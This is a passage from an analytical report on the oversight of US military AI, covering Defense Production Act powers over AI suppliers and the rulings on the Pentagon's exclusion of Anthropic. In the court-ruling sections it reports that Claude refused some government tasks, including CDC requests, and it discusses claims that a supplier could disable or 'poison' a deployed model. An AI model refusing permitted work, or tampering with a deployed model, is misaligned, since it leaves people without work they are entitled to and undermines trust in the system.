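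The civilian harm teams that Hegseth largely dismantled before the Minab strike were also fairly new. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered their creation in 2022, after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Congress then required DoD to have a permanent centre for civilian protection. The law makes the centre hard to abolish but does little to protect it from staff cuts. Hegseth has said he wants more lethal forces, and in September 2025 he promised officers an end to "stupid rules of engagement".

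In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, whose previous top lawyer had retired. He said he didn't want lawyers who would be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. That September he approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to work temporarily as immigration judges. Many of them would not have advised on strikes or weapons, so the number does not measure the loss of legal review. The removals may matter more, because junior lawyers could conclude that an objection would hurt their careers. A count of objections before and after February 2025 would help show whether that happened, but nobody has published one.

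President Trump dismissed DoD's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. The White House cited changing priorities. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful because Congress had not received the required notice, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In December 2025, Storch's former office, under an acting head, published a critical report on Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen. The dismissal did not stop the office from criticising the secretary, but it may have made staff more cautious in choosing subjects.

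### What Congress asked for and received

Congress, where Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, scrutinised the changes at the test office. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the reorganisation, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Congress also told the office to explain within 60 days how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

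In the August letter, members of the armed services committees ask Hegseth 26 questions, including which studies justified the cuts and whether defence companies helped to choose the programmes that left the oversight list. They also object that the office's annual reports have disappeared from its website. The unclassified reports gave journalists and legislators without clearances one of their few independent accounts of how weapons performed. GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 on how DoD tests weapons. The department fully agreed with seven, but according to the letter it had not addressed any of them by August.

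The Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in a letter on 21 September that "recent events" had made them more concerned that agencies were putting faster AI adoption ahead of governance. Such letters can attract attention, but members of the minority usually can't force a reply. On the Iran war, the House bill's demand for the Minab report is more specific, but the bill is not yet law.

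Reports to Congress may also become less informative. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees DoD's AI office, described having a model draft one in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune. Part of the 200 hours is presumably spent asking programme staff for facts and settling disagreements, which is how a department discovers problems it should report. The saving would still be sensible for a report that few people read. Committees could protect themselves by also asking for the underlying documents.

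Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027, so they will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Subpoenas are harder to enforce than to issue, because Congress can hold someone in contempt but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit can take years. The White House has already told agencies to get its permission before letting employees testify.

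### The order on contractors and Congress

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires all federal contractors and their subcontractors to notify the White House and the agency they work for immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must coordinate their response with the White House and withhold anything the administration considers covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal communications confidential. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) reports that a company that refuses could lose its contracts and be barred from winning new ones.

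The administration argues that officials will share less with contractors if they expect Congress to see what they share, and that companies may not know which information the executive has an interest in protecting. This concern is reasonable for classified plans or candid advice to the president, but much less persuasive for test results, invoices and records of how often a model failed. An agency needs those from a supplier whether or not Congress might see them.

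There are several legal objections to the order. The Associated Press notes in *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding*, published by the Los Angeles Times, that executive privilege is far from absolute. It is also doubtful how far the privilege covers a private company's records. Since 1927 the Supreme Court has recognised that Congress can compel private people to give evidence it needs to make laws. A statute also protects defence contractors' employees who report serious waste, danger or lawbreaking to members of Congress, and an executive order can't repeal it.

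The president may also lack the authority to impose these conditions. The order's stated aim is to improve "economy and efficiency" in contracting, the wording of a 1949 law that presidents have used to set terms for contractors. Courts have accepted some of those terms and rejected others. In several cases they rejected President Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. A court would probably ask how closely the duty to report Congress's questions relates to economical and efficient purchasing.

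The order could delay answers to Congress even if a court eventually blocks it. Suppose a committee subpoenas Palantir's records on the Maven function that rechecks old intelligence, and the White House tells the company to withhold them. Palantir would have to risk either contempt of Congress or the loss of its federal contracts. Governments provide roughly half of its revenue, so it would have more to lose than OpenAI or Google. The order could also discourage the kind of quiet tips from contractors' employees that gave the Truman Committee some of its best cases. It is unclear whether a question from GAO, which works for Congress, would count as a congressional request.

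### Parliaments and auditors in Britain, Israel and Ukraine

British parliamentary committees have examined military AI, but ministers are free to reject their advice. In *Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI and what it was doing. The committee's main complaint was that the ministry was moving too slowly. Parliamentary scrutiny can therefore increase state demand for AI as well as restrain it.

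Israel's State Comptroller, the national auditor, began an inquiry into the failures around the attack of 7 October 2023 while the country was still fighting. In June 2024 the High Court suspended the part that dealt with the military and the internal security service, after petitioners and the military objected. The suspension shows how a war can postpone an audit of the armed forces, though the inquiry was not about targeting software. The parliamentary committee that oversees the military hears much of its evidence in secret, so the public can't tell how closely members have questioned officers about Lavender.

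Ukraine has kept more financial oversight than one might expect in wartime. Martial law has prevented elections, so voters cannot replace their parliament. But when journalists revealed in January 2023 that the defence ministry was paying inflated prices for soldiers' food, a deputy minister resigned and parliament required the ministry to publish prices for many non-lethal goods. In July 2025 parliament took away the independence of the two main anti-corruption agencies, then restored it nine days later after street protests and pressure from the European Union. Within days, the agencies announced that they had uncovered a scheme to buy drones at inflated prices and that they suspected a member of parliament of involvement.

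These events support the theory that people who carry a war's burdens can demand scrutiny in return. Ukrainians were paying for the war and serving in it, and they protested during Russian bombardment. But the scrutiny they won was mostly of prices and bribes, and an auditor can check whether a drone was overpriced without knowing how often its software picks the wrong vehicle.

### Which changes the Iran war can explain

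The main American cuts to oversight came before the bombing of Iran began in February 2026. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, and Hegseth removed the senior lawyers and reduced the test office between February and May 2025. The new administration's wish for speed and for tighter control over its own officials explains these cuts better than the war does. The administration justified them partly by rivalry, with Hegseth describing military AI as a race in which moving too slowly was the greater danger.

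Party politics doesn't explain all of the weakness either. The responsible-AI council stopped meeting during Biden's presidency, and the drafts the inspector general criticised date from the same period. GAO began its review of AI projects after a request in a 2024 Senate report, when Democrats controlled the chamber, and its review of the test office after a request from a Republican-chaired committee.

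The order on contractors is the most clearly partisan of the changes. Trump signed it less than three weeks after the elections, when Democrats were preparing to investigate federal contracts with companies linked to his family. The order covers suppliers of military AI, though he may not have had military AI in mind.

The war probably increased demand for scrutiny more than it increased scrutiny itself. It gave legislators a specific disaster to ask about, while the department kept its own findings secret. The change of majority in January will be a rough test of how much party control matters. If committees then hold many more hearings on military AI without new fighting or another disaster, the change of party will be the more likely reason.

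## Emergency powers over AI suppliers

President Trump's order on contractors relies on the government's power as a customer, so a company can avoid it by giving up federal work. Emergency powers can also apply to a company that doesn't want the government's business. For American AI suppliers, the most important source of these powers is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed it for the Korean War, but the president can use most of it without a war or a declared emergency.

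### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The Act originally had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let four of them lapse, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and to control prices and wages, according to congressional testimony by Nicastro (2024). The remaining three let the government place orders, finance production and collect information.

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a defence order, known as a rated order, and put it ahead of other work. *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the supplier to fill the order whatever else it has promised and bars it from charging the government more for the disruption. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The Act protects the supplier from claims by customers whose deliveries are late because of the order. Title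 I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" (statutory text on FindLaw). During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration metals such as copper between military and civilian factories.

Title III helps companies expand production through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and DoD requested $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The largest items are for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Title III could also help pay for chips or data centres, but subsidies and purchases above $50 million for a single shortfall generally need an act of Congress. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) finds that the Act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but has a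 mixed record of making lasting improvements to the defence industry.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act defines "national defense" to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have used this breadth to subsidise favoured industries. The title also lets competitors cooperate under voluntary agreements, with some protection from antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump turned to this power for munitions in June 2026, during the war with Iran. AI companies could use a similar agreement to plan how to share scarce chips.

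In October 2023, President Biden used Title VII's power to collect information to impose reporting requirements on AI companies. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to report on the training, the results of safety tests and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report them. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold in about 11.6 days (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds). Boak (2024) reported the start of the scheme in January 2024 in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Trump revoked the scheme a year later.

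The Act currently expires on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of part of the stopgap funding law, contains the extension from 30 September. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025.

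During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts but can arguably place further orders under those they have already signed, the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A lapse in December would therefore prevent a new Title I order to an unwilling AI company, but not a voluntary agreement like the one on munitions.

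### Three possible orders to an AI company

The government would have the strongest case if it only wanted a company to serve it first. A rated order could move DoD's requests to the front of the queue when demand for a model exceeds capacity. Agencies already use such orders for software and IT services, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the power well established (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

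The company would have a better argument if the government wanted an unreleased model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a supplier can normally reject a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. This exemption could protect a model that only the company's own researchers use. It probably wouldn't have protected Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic offered that model to selected outside organisations. The Commerce Department can also override the exemption, according to the rules reproduced by FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

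An order to supply computing capacity is closer to what Congress had in mind in 1950. Like copper, chips are scarce enough that the government might have to ration them. The allocation power covers facilities and services, so it covers a data centre and the computing it provides. A cloud company would also find it hard to claim that it doesn't sell computing.

However, presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, a president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship. An AI company could also try to protect the chips it uses for its own research. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and has rented out 20,000 of them over the past two years.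 If the rule for goods applied in the same way, it would have to accept rated orders for 20,000 chips but could keep the other 80,000, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

The hardest case is an order to supply the same model without the limits in the supplier's contract. The government could argue that this changes only the terms, not the product, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The company could answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted model to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product. The regulations also let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers. Rozenshtein thinks neither side has a decisive argument, though the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. A company that had already dropped the same limits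 for another customer would have a weaker case.

The government might instead order the company to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks. It could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and that some agencies believe companies must accept orders for things they don't normally make. Anthropic has already made versions of Claude for national security agencies, and these refuse less often, so the government could describe retraining as a further adjustment.

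Baker replies that if Congress had wanted to compel companies to make new products, it should have written that clearly. Retraining could also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's training choices as expression, which is unsettled. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but the government was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act. In practice, engineers who objected to the work could also resign, because Title I doesn't apply to employment contracts.

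### The threat against Anthropic

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Act to obtain its software anyway. Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War with Anthropic* (2026) gives the deadline as 5:01 pm on 27 February.

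The reports don't establish which order Hegseth had in mind. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, said that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force it to supply a product it considered unsafe (AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026)). The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic's technology was a danger and the other that it was essential to national defence. DoD could have replied that the danger was depending on a supplier that might refuse, but that would be a better reason to switch suppliers than to compel Anthropic.

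Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and chosen to exclude Anthropic instead. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the Act could have forced the company to comply. The threat may still have influenced other companies.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). That support has held so far. Seven weeks after the warning, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. But the bill would also restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and would generally limit control of a civilian market to one year.

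### How national emergencies begin and persist

The bill's requirement for a declared emergency may not restrain a president much, because emergencies are easy to declare and hard to end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring an emergency gives a president access to well over 100 powers in other statutes, though he must name the ones he intends to use. A declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it earlier with a joint resolution, but if the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

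Roughly 50 national emergencies are in force, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. They are weaker evidence for Higgs's ratchet than their number makes them seem, because most of them keep particular foreign sanctions in place. Some emergencies also end, as the COVID-19 emergency did in 2023 when Biden signed a resolution ending it.

Most of the sanctions depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, the act lets him block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. A president might also use it to stop an AI company from serving certain foreign customers, but it gives him no general power to make an American company supply DoD.

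### Steel mills and tariffs

The Supreme Court's best-known limit on emergency power comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions. The administration had not met those conditions and considered one of the procedures too slow, so it relied on the president's general constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

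In an opinion that judges still use, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorisation, less certain power when Congress has been silent, and the least when acting against its will. A president who seized an AI company today would have to justify doing so after Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse. The other seizure law, part of the Selective Service Act, still lets the government take over a company's plant if the company refuses certain military orders. That law covers "articles or materials", so it may not apply to a model that a company provides as an online service.

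The Supreme Court set a newer limit on emergency powers on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording from Congress before the executive can claim a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. An AI company could use the ruling to challenge an order to retrain a model, but the government would have a stronger case than it had on tariffs because the Defense Production Act explicitly lets the president direct American companies.

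Court rulings may also come too late to affect the war. Truman's seizure lasted 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against it, and the tariff ruling came about a year after Trump imposed the first of the tariffs. But an AI company could ask for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. Courts may also side with the president, as the Supreme Court did in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), when it upheld the use of emergency powers over Iranian assets to carry out the agreement that freed the American hostages.

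### Mobilisation law in China, Ukraine and Britain

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", even in peacetime. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, officials can direct production and requisition civilian property, with compensation, once the national legislature's standing committee has ordered mobilisation. Since 2021 a separate defence law has allowed mobilisation when China's "development interests" are under threat, as well as its sovereignty or security. Chinese law sets formal limits on these powers, but courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company would have little chance of blocking an order.

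Ukraine's martial law lets the state use companies' capacity for defence and take private property. The president proclaims martial law, but parliament must approve the decree and has usually renewed it for 90 days at a time. When the state can't pay beforehand, it must pay later, which can mean years after the war. In November 2022 the state took over stakes in five large companies, including the aircraft-engine maker Motor Sich. It can also requisition a local data centre, but these powers are of little use for obtaining frontier AI because the companies that make it are abroad. To use an American company's model, Ukraine has to persuade the company to allow it.

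British emergency law has tighter time limits. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations to requisition property if war, terrorism or another serious emergency threatens the country and existing law is not enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. No government has used these powers. When British Steel's blast furnaces were at risk of closing in April 2025, ministers instead recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and it passed a law that day letting them direct steel companies. This weakens the argument that a government needs broad standing powers because legislatures are too slow, at least where ministers have a majority and the problem is public.

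### The case for and against state ownership

An American president would need Congress's authorization to take over an AI company outright, but the government can more easily buy shares in one. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, and in August the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The Senate defence bill would limit the Pentagon's direct investments, create an oversight board and require briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

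Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would run some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks private companies can't protect the most dangerous models from foreign spies and shouldn't control technology with such military power. Supporters of state control can also argue that one national project would end the race between American companies. State ownership would also prevent a supplier from withdrawing during a war and give the public a share of the profits.

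The strongest objection to state ownership is that it would weaken oversight, because the government would be a leading AI company's owner, customer and regulator at once. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit because it was a separate company with its own terms, and a state-owned supplier would be much less likely to do that. Even a small stake creates a conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $10 billion, a government with 10% of the shares would lose $1 billion by enforcing it.

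Government ownership would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation and the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers could leave, and foreign customers might stop trusting the product. A national project would not end the race with China and could intensify it if Chinese leaders saw the project as preparation for war.

The government could also get some of what it wants without owning a company. It could build its own data centres and pay companies to run models in them, much as the Defense Plant Corporation owned factories that private companies operated. Congress could also set the rules for military AI, as Rozenshtein recommends, so that neither a supplier nor the defence secretary decides alone what a model may do. State control is easier to justify if a model is too dangerous for any private company to guard, but a contract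 or a priority order would be enough if the government only wants faster access to a model already on sale.

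## Court rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The administration excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it to supply Claude, and the company sued. By late September 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of the dispute.

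### The two limits and the February deadline

DoD began using Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, in March 2025. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what DoD staff asked the model and had no technical way to block forbidden uses. Similar limits were in force when DoD gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

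In autumn 2025 DoD wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

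Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set the deadline of 27 February. At the meeting, he said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". Amodei publicly refused DoD's terms on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Taken literally, his announcement would have barred a company that repaired Army trucks from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

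Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking most of the measures until she could decide the case. If DoD was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

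### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two separate laws to exclude it. Congress wrote Section 3252 of title 10 after becoming concerned in 2010 that suppliers' components could carry malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the executive branch.

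| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | National security systems | Government information technology more generally |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
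| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance, though the Constitution may | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the official can postpone if the need is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required, but can also wait in urgent cases |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

A company has 60 days to challenge a Section 4713 exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The Section 3252 case went to Lin's court in San Francisco.

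### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin decided the case without a trial because the parties did not dispute the main facts. She held that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk because the definition is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and the company had argued openly over contract terms.

The government's whole analysis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence showed that it couldn't, because a deployed model doesn't change, the company has no access to it, and DoD and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. The government dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left DoD's distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to treat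 the company differently.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical notices without that explanation, so the committees had less to question him about. DoD's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, although he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

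To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that Anthropic had met its test and that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way anyway. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

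Lin also gave weight to the timing of the measures, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence, because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei published that statement. DoD argued that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Michael's wording is harder for DoD to explain, because a company's complaints to reporters are poor evidence that it will sabotage its own software.

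Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling permanently blocked the Section 3252 designation but left DoD free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

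### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). But they thought the danger of "judicial management" of DoD's AI supply "during an active military conflict" outweighed a financial risk to one company (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

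Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao pressed Anthropic at the May hearing on how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that Hegseth had acted within his statutory and constitutional authority. The ruling depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so DoD did not have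 to show malice.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory influence it through updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. In one known example from 2025, Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence.

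A practical argument for the majority's reading is that when a model refuses an urgent request, the supplier's good intentions don't help the officer using it. But lawyers usually read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it, and here those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority's reading is also very broad. Under it, a company that updates its mapping software could also count as a risk, because it controls how that software works. The official would still have to find the exclusion necessary, but that is a weak limit if judges nearly always accept such findings.

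Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary almost certainly omits a "not", because that view would have supported the majority on the main statutory question.

### How both rulings can stand

Each designation is a separate legal act, so striking down one does not cancel the other. The statutes also define risk differently. A supplier that insists on its own terms may not be an "adversary" under Section 3252 but could still be "any person" whose control of a product creates a risk under Section 4713.

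While both rulings stand, DoD can keep Claude out of its purchases, including products that other contractors supply. It can't enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, so a contractor that repairs trucks could still use Claude for its emails. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government needed only one win to create legal risks for contractors that rely on Anthropic's models. That win made less difference to DoD's own use of Claude, because the department had almost finished moving to other models.

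The statutes can't explain the courts' disagreement about retaliation, because that is a constitutional question. Lin found that DoD had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected that claim. Part of the difference may be that Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, which made a punitive motive easier to see. But she found the formal designation retaliatory too, and both courts were judging decisions that Hegseth made at the same time in the same dispute.

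The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August that DoD should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, that court's majority accepted that DoD could act immediately and treated the missing steps as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Anthropic had argued that the claimed danger was hard to reconcile with an order that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months. DoD could answer that it needed time to replace a tool its forces were using in a war.

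The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind Lin, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take the case.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the three-judge panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary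 "virtually unchecked power".

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. This argument is hard to accept if the majority's reading applies to any supplier that controls its own software, though the court may never face another dispute quite like this one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree to a rehearing because it reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence without a count of the similar rulings that the court left alone. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

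The docket lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic before the September ruling and one for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. In a brief described by Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued that courts should apply ordinary judicial review even when the government invokes national security. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity, although their companies could gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

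### What the cases show about courts in wartime

In the April order, the judges gave the active conflict as a reason for leaving the designation in place, which is direct evidence that a war can affect a ruling. But Lin had ruled against the government two weeks earlier, during the same war, so the judges' views may matter as much as the conflict. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, Biden appointed Lin, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson to the appeals court, so the split doesn't follow party lines exactly.

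Both lawsuits came from one dispute, so they are not independent tests of how courts behave. There is also no matching peacetime case. Epstein and colleagues tentatively suggested that in war cases the Supreme Court focuses on whether the government followed proper procedure. Lin's ruling partly fits that pattern, but the D.C. Circuit excused the procedural failings.

Lin's case also supports Cole and Holmes's argument for checks in an emergency. Court review exposed a central factual mistake in the government's case that nobody in DoD had corrected before Hegseth acted. Lin noted that the government had complied with her injunction for over five months without identifying any harm. That does not prove that review was harmless, because DoD could still exclude Anthropic under the Section 4713 designation, which remained in force throughout. A better test would be a case in which a court blocked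 every measure and DoD had to keep dealing with a supplier it distrusted.

The preliminary injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the bombing of Iran was still under way. Lin's final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's took 200. A company in a similar dispute would therefore depend heavily on interim relief. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect, and a smaller supplier might not survive long enough to benefit from winning.

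### Oversight or a private veto

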